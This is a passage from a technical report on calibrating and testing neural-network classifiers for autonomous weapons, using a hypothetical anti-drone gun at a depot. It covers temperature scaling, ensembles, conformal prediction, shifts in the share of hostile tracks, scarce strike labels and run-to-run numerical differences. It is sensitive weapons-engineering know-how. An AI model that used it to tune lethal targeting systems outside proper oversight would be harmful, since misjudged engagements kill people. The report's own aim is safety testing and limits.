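A temperature above 1 lowers the top score, and one below 1 raises it. If training has doubled the logits of the example image to 6.0, 3.0 and 0.4, "tank" scores 0.95, and dividing the logits by T = 2 returns the score to 0.78. To find T, a developer runs the network on labelled images that it did not train on and picks the value with the lowest log loss, which takes a fraction of a second. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted labels and the accuracy do not change.

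The improvement on familiar data is large:

| Source | Network and images | ECE before | ECE after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guo and colleagues | 110-layer network, small photographs in 100 classes | 0.165 | 0.013 |
| Guo and colleagues | 50-layer network, 200 bird species | 0.092 | 0.019 |
| Hekler and colleagues | ConvNeXt, ImageNet | 0.094 | 0.016 |
| Hekler and colleagues | Vision Transformer, ImageNet | 0.038 | 0.021 |

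More flexible corrections can fit better but need more data. On the bird images, a method that mixes all the logits raised the error from 0.092 to 0.211 because it had far too many parameters to fit. In Hekler and colleagues' tests, isotonic regression, which maps raw scores to observed accuracy using a step function that never decreases, beat temperature scaling on ImageNet. On their four sets of medical images, temperature scaling and a close variant were the most reliable.

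The little evidence from military data also favours the simple method, temperature scaling. Lee and Kim (2025), in *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks*, compared corrections on MSTAR, a public set of 3,671 radar images of military vehicles. They trained on images taken at one downward angle and tested on images taken at others. Temperature scaling gave the most consistent improvement, while isotonic regression and a binning method helped little or made calibration worse. With a tenth of the training images, changing one setting of the binning method moved its ECE from 0.30 to 0.06. A programme with few labelled images would struggle to choose that setting.

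On board a weapon, temperature scaling takes one division per class and needs no extra network. But it comes with no guarantee, and it doesn't help the classifier tell drones from gulls. With only two classes, as at the depot, it never changes the order of the scores, so any gulls that score as high as the drones will still do so after the correction. Its effect on the gun is the same as moving the threshold. For example, with T = 2, a threshold of 0.99 on the corrected score corresponds to 0.9999 on the raw score. A single T also fits the average of all outputs, so the highest scores may still be wrong, and testers still have to count the errors above the threshold.

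Labels can also be a source of error. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) compares scores with the spread of labels that several people gave an image, rather than with the majority label alone. If six analysts call a blurred vehicle a tank and four call it a truck, a test set that records only "tank" rewards a score near 1.0 for "tank".

### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of networks whose scores the system averages. Developers usually train them on the same data from different random starts. On a clear image of a tank, five such networks may all score close to 0.97. On a strange vehicle, they might score "tank" at 0.99, 0.95, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.40. The average is 0.76, which is below a threshold of 0.90, although two of the five networks would have exceeded that threshold alone.

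Ensembles don't guarantee calibration either, because all five networks can make the same mistake if it comes from the data they share. Five networks also need five times the computation and storage of a single network with temperature scaling. If one takes 30 milliseconds to run, five in sequence take 150. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tried up to 50 networks and found that five gave most of the benefit. Monte Carlo dropout stores only one network, but it must run that network many times and involves randomness, which an ensemble of fixed networks does not.

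Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models and found that even ensembles of three improved calibration on both familiar and shifted data. Correcting each network's confidence scores before averaging gave better results on shifted data, while correcting after averaging was often better on familiar data. A weapons programme would normally want to correct before averaging, even though this may give slightly worse results in the acceptance test. Ensembles of networks that started from large pretrained models performed best overall.

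### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels, and guarantees that the set contains the right one at a chosen rate. The common version, called split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Set aside n labelled examples that the network did not train on, and choose an acceptable miss rate α, such as 5%.
2. For each example, calculate 1 minus the score of its true label. A high value means that the classifier did badly.
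3. Sort these values and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off q.
4. For a new image, return every label whose score is at least 1 − q.

With 199 examples and α = 5%, the cut-off is the 190th value. If that value is 0.80, the set contains every label scoring 0.20 or more. An image with scores of 0.78 for "tank", 0.17 for "truck" and 0.05 for "bus" gets the set {tank}. An image with scores of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05 for the same labels gets {tank, truck}. A weapon could be programmed to act only when the set has one label.

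The guarantee is:

P(true label is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds for any network, however badly calibrated, as long as the new image and the set-aside examples are exchangeable. This means roughly that they come from the same source, so nobody could tell from the data which one came last. The method needs very little computation on board, since the system only compares each score with a stored number.

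The depot needs a limit on wrongful engagements, which the coverage guarantee does not provide. Suppose 10,000 tracks pass and the gun engages the 500 whose set is {hostile drone}. Coverage of 99% allows about 100 sets without the true label, and all 100 could be among those 500. One engagement in five would then be wrongful. The developer could instead calibrate the cut-off on harmless objects alone, which would guarantee that the gun engages at most 1% of them on average. That is more useful, but the number of wrongful engagements would still depend on how many harmless objects fly past.

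*Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that coverage is an average that need not hold for each subgroup, and that it can fall below the stated level in a particular deployment. The second problem arises because true coverage depends on which examples happen to be set aside. With 199 examples and a 95% target, it varies between samples with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, so a given weapon could easily have 93% coverage. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) adds that the sets can become uninformative when the underlying model is inaccurate or overconfident. A classifier that returns {hostile drone, other} for every track has perfect coverage but never singles out a target, so the gun never fires.

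### The Air Force test reported in 2021

The best-known military example of a failure under changed conditions is an experimental target recogniser that Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described in 2021. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program did well on data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It was then given data from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said it was now right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its own estimate was 90%.

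If every output scored 0.9, a commander acting on 100 of them would expect 10 errors and get 75. Temperature scaling on the first sensor's images would not have corrected this overconfidence, because those images showed no sign of it. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. Defense One points out that the military often has plenty of imagery from one viewpoint, such as overhead, and very little from any other.

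The account is plausible, but it rests on one general's remarks. He did not say how many images the test used, whether "90 percent" was an average score, or how much of the failure came from the angle, the sensor or the number of missiles. In 2026 Air Force Times also overstated the result, writing that the program had scored 25% "in real conditions", though Simpson had described a test. The account is a useful warning, but its numbers are not a sound basis for predicting how another classifier will behave.

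The same article repeats Pentagon figures, published by Bloomberg in 2024, for the Maven Smart System. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. The figures cover only accuracy, not confidence scores. But if a correction lowered Maven's average confidence score to 0.60 to match its overall accuracy, and the scores then stayed the same in fog, they would be at least 0.30 too high on average.

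### Controlled studies of shifted data

Researchers can study the same problem more carefully by distorting test images in known ways. Ovadia and colleagues applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. They corrected or trained the networks on clean images only, then measured ECE on each of the 80 distorted versions of ImageNet:

| Method | Computation per image | Median ECE | ECE exceeded in a quarter of cases |
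| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | One network | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | One network | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One network, run 128 times | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble | Ten networks | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Every method got worse as the distortion grew. Ensembles did best here, but on a set of smaller photographs their calibration error still exceeded 0.11 in a quarter of cases. On a third dataset, of advertisement clicks, calibration was slightly worse with temperature scaling than with no correction.

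Another of their experiments is closer to the depot's problem. They trained networks on DNA from ten kinds of bacteria, then tested them on a mixture of DNA from those ten and 60 others. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions with a confidence score of 0.9 or higher were correct. Any threshold a programme had set using only the ten familiar kinds would have been unreliable on the mixture.

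Hekler and colleagues tested their six networks on 97 shifted versions of ImageNet. On a version made of newly collected photographs, ECE rose by between 0.016 and 0.051 for the older designs but fell by between 0.022 and 0.037 for the current ones. This apparent improvement probably occurred because the current designs' scores had started too low relative to accuracy, and shift makes scores too high, so the two errors partly cancelled.

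Fitting the correction on clean images can remove that margin. For a current design called EVA, temperature scaling fitted on clean images increased ECE by 0.018 at the second-strongest level of distortion and by 0.034 at the strongest, compared with leaving the scores uncorrected. A programme that corrects an underconfident network should therefore test the corrected and uncorrected versions under the worst conditions it expects before choosing one.

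Expecting the cancelling errors in a military classifier would be unwise. When Hekler and colleagues retrained the networks on medical images and distorted the pictures of skin lesions, the older pattern returned, with calibration error rising with the error rate for all designs. They attribute the better results on ImageNet to pretraining on vast numbers of similar photographs. Infrared and radar images of vehicles are closer to the medical case, since they are far scarcer and look little like photographs from the web.

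Roschewitz and colleagues used real changes in data, such as a different hospital scanner or photographs from another region, rather than artificial distortion. They found that a single network's scores became more reliable on shifted data when pictures of surface textures, unrelated to the task, were added to the images used for the correction. About one texture picture for every ten ordinary images worked well. The addition often worsened calibration on familiar data, and the improvement did not carry over to ensembles, where the extra pictures often did harm. Methods designed for shifted data did not clearly beat this simple addition.

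Good calibration also does not restore lost accuracy. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment in which Kuzucu and colleagues added fog to street scenes. Isotonic regression improved the detector's calibration, but the detector still placed its boxes less accurately in fog. The same review notes that detectors under distribution shift fail mostly by missing objects, and that a threshold chosen on familiar data does not guarantee any particular miss rate in new conditions. At the depot, drones that the detector missed in fog would reach the ammunition even if every score the gun acted on were correct.

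### When only the proportions change

Scores can become wrong when the proportion of hostile tracks changes, even if drones and gulls look exactly as they did in the test. Suppose developers calibrate a classifier on 10,000 tracks, half of them hostile. It gives a score of 0.99 to 990 of the 5,000 hostile tracks and 10 of the 5,000 harmless ones, so 99% of the tracks with that score are hostile. In the field, only 5% of tracks are hostile. At the same rates, the classifier would give a score of 0.99 to 99 of 500 hostile tracks and 19 of 9,500 harmless ones. The probability that a track with that score is hostile has fallen to 99 / 118, or about 0.84.

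The general formula uses odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen:

new odds = old odds × (field odds of a hostile track / test odds of a hostile track)

Here the old odds are 99 to 1, the test odds are 1 to 1 and the field odds are 1 to 19. The new odds are therefore 99 to 19. For the same classifier, other proportions give:

| Share of tracks that are hostile | Probability that a track scored 0.99 is hostile | Expected wrongful engagements per 100 at that score |
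| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.99 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.96 | 4 |
| 5% | 0.84 | 16 |
| 2% | 0.67 | 33 |
| 0.1% | 0.09 | 91 |

The depot's requirement is based on one track in five being hostile. If the true share is one in fifty, a track with a score of 0.99 calibrated under that assumption has about a 0.89 probability of being hostile, and the gun's error rate at that score is 11 times what the authority allowed.

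If the field proportions are known, the programme can easily correct the scores by adding a constant to the logit for "hostile drone". Temperature scaling can't do this because it only multiplies the logits. Alternatively, the programme can raise the threshold. If a classifier was calibrated on equal numbers of hostile and non-hostile tracks, but only 5% of tracks in the field are hostile, a track needs a score of about 0.9995 to have a 99% probability of being hostile. Few test sets are large enough to show that scores this high are accurate.

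The share of tracks that are hostile also changes from hour to hour, which is a harder problem. During a raid most tracks may be hostile, while on a quiet morning in the migration season there may be one drone among thousands of birds. The cautious choice is to calibrate for the lowest hostile share expected while the gun is switched on. The gun will then let more drones through during a raid, so the authority might prefer two approved settings with a clear rule for switching between them.

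Conformal prediction's coverage guarantee can also fail when class proportions change. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) showed this by resampling a test set so that only those proportions changed. Coverage had been above the target for some classes and below it for others, so raising the share of poorly covered classes lowered the average.

### Deception and the limits of a guarantee

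The conformal guarantee assumes that field images come from the same distribution as the set-aside examples. That assumption fails when an opponent disguises vehicles, builds decoys or alters what a sensor receives.

Researchers have tried to preserve part of the guarantee by bounding how far coverage can fall. *C-GRPO* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to language models, uses a bound of this kind. Coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the two sources of data, which ranges from 0 for identical sources to 1 for sources with nothing in common. If the distance is 0.05, a 99% guarantee becomes a 94% guarantee. In the paper's tests on increasingly unfamiliar questions, measured coverage stayed well above the bound.

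The better result observed in the test offers little reassurance against an enemy, because the unfamiliar questions were not chosen to defeat the model and an opponent looks for whatever does the most harm. The bound is therefore the relevant figure. However, nobody can measure the distance before seeing the deception, and the bound may guarantee nothing against a disguise unlike anything in the set-aside examples.

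Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, recover some of the lost coverage by recalibrating on new images, using the classifier's own predictions as labels. This makes the prediction sets larger, so a gun that fires only when the set contains a single label would engage fewer targets, which is usually the right result when conditions have changed. But their proof assumes a limit on how far the images shift, and an opponent could cause a larger shift.

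### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

No correction holds in all conditions, so the system needs to detect when it is operating outside those covered by the test. Confidence scores can't reliably show this because they can be high even for unfamiliar inputs. When Ovadia and colleagues gave digit classifiers pictures of letters, most methods produced high scores.

The system already has the range, the sensor's angle, the time and often the weather. The easiest check compares these with the stated operating conditions and does not involve the network. In the Air Force test, a rule that rejected near-vertical views would have detected the change before the program processed any images.

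Detecting other changes requires examining the image itself. The system can measure how far the network's internal description of an object lies from those of the training examples, or how much the members of an ensemble disagree. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* uses a second model designed to predict the first model's failures. Commercial products have similar functions. Unmanned Systems Technology reports that Sightline Intelligence's vision software for drones rejects unfamiliar inputs instead of forcing them into a class. The company also warns that confidence scores in its field express relative certainty, not the probability of being right. Comparing such a score with a threshold of 0.99 derived from costs is therefore a mistake.

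A check for unfamiliar inputs needs its own test, with counts of the unfamiliar objects it missed and the familiar ones it rejected. The check will also miss a change in the proportions of different types of object, because each object still looks familiar.

### Why the truth about a strike is scarce

Checking calibration in the field requires knowing what each object actually was. After a strike, the object may be in pieces on enemy-held ground, and if jamming cut the link, there may be no video of the last seconds. A second look through the same type of sensor may repeat the first mistake. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem for radar even without a strike, because confirming what caused an echo usually takes manual checking, other sensors or later analysis.

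Faster targeting makes the shortage worse. The Air Force's description of targeting ends with the step "assess", but Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* reports an ambition to hit 1,000 targets an hour. If checking one strike took one analyst an hour, that rate would require 1,000 analysts on every shift. But according to Air Force Times, the civilian casualty assessment team at the US command for the Middle East was cut from ten people to one in early 2026.

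Obtaining a single label can take a full investigation. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that American forces hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days of the war with Iran that year. One strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed at least 168 people. Former officials blamed outdated records kept by people rather than a classifier's mistake. Investigators had to work out who was responsible even for such a prominent strike, and most of the others will never get that much scrutiny.

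The labels that do arrive are a biased sample. Strikes with clear video are easier to check, and they tend to happen in good weather, when the classifier also does best. If staff record every destroyed object as hostile unless someone proves otherwise, the classifier will appear very well calibrated even if it isn't. Targets the system declined to engage usually get no label, so nobody learns how many it missed.

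The depot's staff can identify what they shot down more easily than most weapon operators can, because the wreckage falls nearby. They can also get labels without shooting at anything, since the depot's own quadcopters and the hospital's helicopter pass regularly and are known aircraft. With the gun blocked, staff can fly drones of the enemy's type past the sensors every month. The log should record each track's image, score, threshold, model version and conditions, along with what the object was later found to be, which may be "unknown". Staff should randomly select engagements for close checking before anyone has looked at the results.

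### Estimating performance without labels

When labels are missing, engineers may try to estimate accuracy from the model's outputs alone. The simplest method is to use the average confidence score. This is circular, because it works only if the scores are still calibrated. In the Air Force test, the estimate would have been about 90%. Zang and colleagues show that this method tends to overestimate performance when the data have shifted.

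A second method estimates the error rate in the field from the share of confidence scores below a cut-off. If a classifier was wrong on 5% of test images, engineers choose a cut-off that 5% of its test scores fall below, such as 0.70. If 15% of scores in the field are below 0.70, they estimate an error rate of 15%. This method works better than the first when scores are uniformly too high, but it fails when wrong outputs start to score above the cut-off.

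Zang and colleagues propose a third method, which needs no labels and compares the distribution of the detector's outputs with the class proportions in the training data. The more probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other, the lower the estimated performance. On a public dataset of radar measurements, it beat the other label-free methods they tried. But because it uses the training proportions as its reference, a week with few targets could lower the estimate even if the detector still works well.

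These methods are worth running because they can raise an alarm, but none can show that a classifier still meets its limit. As Zang and colleagues note, unlabelled data and outputs generally do not determine true performance without further assumptions, and a new theatre or enemy tactic may break those assumptions.

### Recalibrating and withdrawing the claim

If the team can collect new labelled examples that represent the changed conditions, it can refit the temperature or conformal cut-off and repeat the depot's test on examples not used in the fit.

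Recalibration does not always make the weapon usable again. If the scores from the Air Force's recogniser did not distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones, recalibration would move them all to around 0.25, and the weapon would never act.

*How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) describes software that predicts whether a camera-controlled robot will stay safe over the next moments. When the software detects a shift, it retunes the predictor without labels, which substantially reduced false positives in simulated tasks and on small physical cars. On a weapon, the retuned model would no longer be the one that passed the test, and two munitions that had flown different flights could score the same image differently. It would be safer to collect the data in the field and retune the model on the ground.

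The programme should decide in advance what ends the calibration claim, because commanders will be reluctant to give up an automatic mode in the middle of a campaign. The depot's requirement already calls for a new test after any change to the model, sensors or threshold. The claim could also lapse when any of these happens:

- The share of unfamiliar inputs rises above twice its level in the test.
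- The share of hostile tracks falls below the one assumed in the requirement.
- Intelligence reports a decoy or disguise that the test did not include.
- Checks on 100 randomly chosen engagements find four or more errors.

If the true error rate is exactly 1%, the last rule stops the gun without good reason about 2% of the time. If the rate has risen to 5%, the rule detects this about 74% of the time, but by then the gun will have made around five wrongful engagements among those checked, and more among the rest. Counting outcomes is therefore a backup, and the earlier triggers have to catch most problems.

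When the calibration claim is withdrawn, the system can stay on, with an operator identifying each track or a simpler function taking control. The claim should also expire a fixed time after the last test, say six months, so that it doesn't stay in force just because nobody has checked for problems.

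## Specifying and testing repeatable outputs

The calibration tests described so far assume that a recorded track gets the same score on every playback. Differences in rounding can change the score even though the network's weights are fixed, so two runs may put the same track on opposite sides of the depot's threshold.

### How the order of a sum changes the result

Computers usually store fractional numbers in a floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of leading digits. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven decimal digits. Near 100,000,000 its neighbouring values are 8 apart, so the computer rounds 99,999,999 to 100,000,000. The same three numbers can therefore have two different sums:

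(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 0

In the second line, the computer works out the brackets first, and the 1 disappears in the rounding.

A network adds hundreds or thousands of products to compute each number it passes to the next layer, and these products can be added in many different orders. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, includes a short program that adds eight numbers whose true total is zero. Across 10,000 random orders, the program produces 102 different totals, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

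Tiny numerical differences between processors can change the label a model assigns to an input. *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023) gives an example in which two Intel processors label an input "shirt" with a score of 0.50000011, while an AMD processor running the same model labels it "coat" with a score of 0.49999996.

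If a computer always adds numbers in the same order, it makes the same rounding errors and its output repeats exactly. An engineer who wants repeatable output therefore has to find out what changes the order.

### Why the order changes between runs

Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums among many cores. If each core adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes, the order of addition depends on which cores finish first. Programmers can prevent this by combining the parts in a fixed order, and most routines for running trained networks do so. When Thinking Machines Lab's test program multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes an exception, an operation that repeated exactly on NVIDIA hardware but gave three different outputs in 10,000 runs on AMD hardware.

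Software can also switch between routines. A GPU can compute a convolution, the operation that image networks use to find patterns, with any of several routines that round differently. Some software times these routines just before processing the first image and keeps the fastest. Schlögl and colleagues explain that because the software times each routine only once, other activity on the computer can change which one it picks. They started the same model 33 times on one NVIDIA P100 GPU with the same image, and got six different sequences of routines and four different outputs. A tester who had started the software once and replayed the image 33 times would probably have seen no difference.

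An input's score can also depend on how many other inputs are processed with it. GPUs work faster when they process inputs in batches. In a large batch, each core can do whole sums by itself, but in a small one the software may split each sum between cores to keep them busy, which changes the order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab considers this the main reason online language models give varying answers, since the batch size depends on how many other people are using the service. At the depot, if the classifier processes all the tracks in view as one batch, a drone's score could depend on how many gulls are in the air. An investigator who replayed the drone's track alone might not get the score that caused the gun to fire.

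Researchers disagree about how much of the variation in language-model output is due to cores finishing at different times. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes this effect in its explanation. Thinking Machines Lab quotes that explanation and objects that language models normally run without any sums whose order depends on which core finishes first. The objection looks right, because the company got identical answers by removing only the effect of batch size. The paper's measurements are compatible with the objection, since they compare different batch sizes, numbers of GPUs and types of GPU.

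The output of language models also varies by design, because they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually draw it at random according to the probabilities they have calculated. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is by dividing the logits, as in temperature scaling. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the most probable token. Engineers can instead fix the seed of the random number generator so that the draws repeat. Neither method guarantees the same text if rounding changes the probabilities.

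### How large the differences are

Schlögl and colleagues ran image classifiers on 75 platforms, which differed in processor type, number of cores and memory. The same model and input produced up to 26 different sets of scores. On the 64 platforms without a GPU, outputs differed between platforms but were always repeatable on any one platform. On the 11 with a GPU, 39 of 99 outputs did not repeat. The labels assigned to natural images rarely changed.

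Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, tested four small boards with ARM processors, which are common in phones and embedded devices. A small network gave identical outputs on all four boards when they ran the same type of routine. Switching routines on one board changed the 32-bit output for all 1,000 test images but did not change any labels. On average, about 15 of the 23 binary digits compared still agreed.

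Whether such a difference matters depends on how far the top class leads the others. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026), a study of medical imaging models, describes numerical differences as harmless when that lead is large and observable when they change the top class.

Language models are much more sensitive, because each token they write becomes part of the input for the next, so one changed token can alter everything after it. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and the texts differed further after that.

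Yuan and colleagues ran a model on 500 maths problems in 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. Over 90% of the answers diverged at some point in BF16, a 16-bit format, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit arithmetic. They also found a case where two words were almost tied and the more likely one changed between runs. In one run the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%.

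Many of the diverging texts still reached a correct answer. In BF16, the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across the 12 set-ups was only about 1 percentage point on those 500 problems, but about 9 points on a harder set of 30. A single test run on a small set can therefore make a model look clearly better or worse than it is. If officers use a language model to summarise intelligence reports, it could produce two different summaries of the same report on the same day, and comparing the wording would not show whether the difference matters.

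### What the fixes cost

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the routines so that the order of additions in each sum no longer depends on the batch. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. In a separate speed test of 1,000 requests, the standard software took 26 seconds, the first repeatable version took 55 seconds, and an improved version took 42 seconds.

Repeatable output can also slow service for users who don't need it. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for repeatable output forces the whole batch onto the slower routines, which cut throughput by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) proposes a simpler method that pads the work to a repeatable size so that the fast routines always add in the same order. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) goes further and gets identical results on different types of GPU by restricting all arithmetic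 to one standardised operation.

Higher numerical precision also makes outputs more repeatable, but doesn't guarantee that they will be identical. Yuan and colleagues report that 32-bit arithmetic doubles a language model's memory use and running time compared with the 16-bit format BF16. As a compromise, they store the weights in 16 bits but calculate in 32. This used 34% less memory than full 32-bit operation, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged.

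A product's "deterministic" setting is not sufficient evidence that its outputs repeat. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the repeatable modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models. With one version of Meta's Llama, three of the four configurations gave identical results in every comparison. The fourth matched in only 3 of 384 cases when the program computed a text's probabilities in one pass instead of token by token. With a version of Google's Gemma, all four configurations had mismatches in every kind of test. Qin and colleagues built their own program and proved, under stated assumptions about the compiler and hardware, that its outputs repeat. It passed all 5,488 comparisons, and it generated text faster than vLLM's repeatable modes but more slowly than SGLang's.

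Image classifiers can produce repeatable outputs with less computation by using integer arithmetic. Integer addition is exact as long as the total fits in the available bits, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra converted two standard image networks to 8-bit integers and ran them on 500 images on two different ARM chips. Every output was identical, and on the newer chip the larger network ran about five times faster than it did in 32-bit arithmetic.

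Using whole numbers does not always make outputs repeatable. Some Intel-type processors cap intermediate totals at 32,767. If a sum includes 200 × 90 and 210 × 90, which total 36,900, the processor cuts that total off only if it adds those two products together. *MLVC* (2026), which studies networks for video compression, found that 8-bit models still gave different outputs across most combinations of device and software. It attributes this to possible differences in how the software rounds when converting numbers to 8 bits and back. Converting a model to 8 bits also changes some of the labels it assigns, so the result is a new model that needs its own approval.

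For the depot, fixing the routine and the batch size may be enough. The classifier could always process batches of 32 images, with blanks in any unused slots. This would waste some computation on quiet days, but the number of gulls in view would no longer affect the order of the additions.

### Three levels of repeatability

A programme can require identical bits, scores within a tolerance, or identical decisions. For the depot, the requirements might read:

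| Level | Sample requirement |
| --- | --- |
| Identical bits | Given the same recorded sensor data and starting state, every output shall be identical bit for bit on all units with the processor, driver, software and model versions in the annex, however many other tracks are in view. |
| Within a tolerance | Given the same data and starting state, the lead of the "hostile drone" logit over the "other" logit shall not differ by more than 0.01 between any two approved units or any two runs. |
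| Identical decision | Given the same data and starting state, no approved unit shall fire on a track on which another approved unit holds fire. |

A requirement for bit-identical outputs is the easiest to check, because any difference is a failure and nobody has to set a tolerance. But it applies only to the versions listed in the annex. If a supplier stops making the processor, the programme has to buy old stock or show that a new processor produces the same bits.

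A tolerance lets the programme use several types of processor and protects other software that reads the scores. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra point out that differences in a model's continuous outputs affect anything that uses them, such as a calibration step or an audit log, even when no label changes. The tolerance should apply to the logits, because the same difference in score matters much more near 1.0 than in the middle of the range. A difference of 0.01 in the logit lead changes the odds by about 1% wherever it occurs.

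Requiring identical decisions addresses the harm most directly and leaves engineers free to change anything that does not affect the gun. But testing only decisions can miss a fault until it pushes a score across the threshold. A new driver might lower every score by 0.002 without changing a decision on any recorded track, and then change one in the field. A system with a single threshold also cannot guarantee identical decisions unless its scores are identical, since even a tiny difference can change a decision.

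### A score at the edge of the threshold

With two classes, a score of 0.99 corresponds to a logit lead of ln 99, or about 4.595. BF16 cannot store that number. Its nearest values are 4.59375 and 4.625, and if the logit for "other" is 0, they give these scores:

| Logit for "hostile drone" | Score | Gun |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.59375 | 0.98999 | Holds fire |
| 4.625 | 0.99029 | Fires |

The smallest possible rounding difference in BF16 therefore determines whether the gun fires. It would also exceed the tolerance of 0.01, so a depot classifier should not produce its final logits in that format.

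The differences are much smaller in 32-bit arithmetic, but a system that runs all day will still produce some scores that rounding can move across the threshold. If rounding moves scores by up to 0.000001, and 2% of all scores are spread evenly between 0.985 and 0.995, about one score in 250,000 is close enough to the 0.99 threshold to end up on either side. With ten tracks in view and ten scores a second for each, the depot gets such a score about every 40 minutes. Most will make little difference, because the track's next score will be clearly above or below the threshold.

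Adding a margin to the threshold does not prevent this, because scores can also fall close to the new threshold. But a margin can protect the original limit. At a score of 0.99, a tolerance of 0.01 in the logit lead corresponds to a difference of about 0.0001 in the score. If the gun fires only at scores of 0.9902 or above, it will never fire on a track that another approved unit would score below 0.99.

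A hold-over rule uses one threshold to start an action and a lower one to stop it, so that small changes in the score don't reverse the decision. For example, the gun could start an engagement at 0.992 and break it off only if the score falls below 0.990. A score that wavers by 0.0001 around either threshold then cannot switch the gun on and off repeatedly. The lower threshold should be the authority's 0.99, because a gun that started at 0.99 and continued down to 0.97 could fire on tracks whose current score was below the level the authority chose.

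Rounding can still change whether the gun fires at all on a track that peaks very close to 0.992. Where that is unacceptable, the programme can refer tracks between 0.990 and 0.992 to an operator. This range is about 20 times as wide as the tolerance, so rounding may turn "fire" into "ask the operator", but never into "hold fire". If no operator is available, the gun can wait for the next image, but it will then never engage a track that stays in this range.

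Both methods let some drones come closer before the gun fires, so the team has to recheck that 80% of drones reach the higher threshold in time. A hold-over rule also makes each decision depend on earlier scores. Those scores are stored state, like the Patriot's clock reading, so a replay has to start with the same scores.

### Replaying recorded inputs

To test any of the three requirements, the team plays the same recordings through the system many times and compares the logs:

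1. Record the data as they leave the sensor, before any software compresses or decodes them. *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020) ran the same photographs through one network on several phones. Two phones agreed with each other but not with the rest, probably because they decoded JPEG files differently. With PNG files, which store pixels exactly, all the phones agreed.
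2. Include many tracks with scores close to the threshold. A randomly chosen set may contain none, and the test would then say little about decisions.
3. Use several units, including the oldest and newest approved hardware. Run each one cold, at room temperature and hot, with one track in view and with many.
4. Restart the software before each replay, since some programs choose their routines only when they start.
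5. Log the scores, the decision, the time, the software versions and the routines that actually ran. Add a hash of each input and output, which is a short fingerprint that changes if any bit changes.
6. Count the outputs with different bits, find the largest difference in logit lead, and list every decision that changed. Where outputs differ, compare the network's layers one by one to find where the difference starts.

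The record of which routines ran is easy to overlook. In one of Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra's early experiments, the software accepted their request for a particular set of routines but ran the default set without warning. They had therefore been comparing the default set with itself, so they left those runs out of their results.

Heat does not normally change the arithmetic of a working chip. One tested board reached 88 to 91 °C, which made its response times less regular but did not affect the correctness of its outputs. Heat can still change the output indirectly by slowing the processor, which can cause the system to skip video frames or to choose a different routine when it selects the fastest one at startup.

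More restarts make the test more likely to find rare faults. If the software picks an unusual routine at one start in 100, a test with 20 restarts has an 18% chance of including such a start. Testing five units at three temperatures and three loads, with 20 restarts per combination, gives 900 replays. A replay of 200 tracks of 20 seconds each takes 67 minutes, so five units running in parallel need a little over eight days. If all 900 replays match, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than about one start in 300 gives a different result, as long as the starts are independent and the test settings resemble those in service.

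Repeatability tests for language models need a few more comparisons. Qin and colleagues ran each request alone and in batches of different sizes, split long inputs into pieces of different lengths, and compared fresh calculations with ones that reused stored results. They caution that a pass covers only the cases tested. A mismatch shows that the numbers vary, but whether that is a fault depends on the intended use.

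### When the input changes slightly

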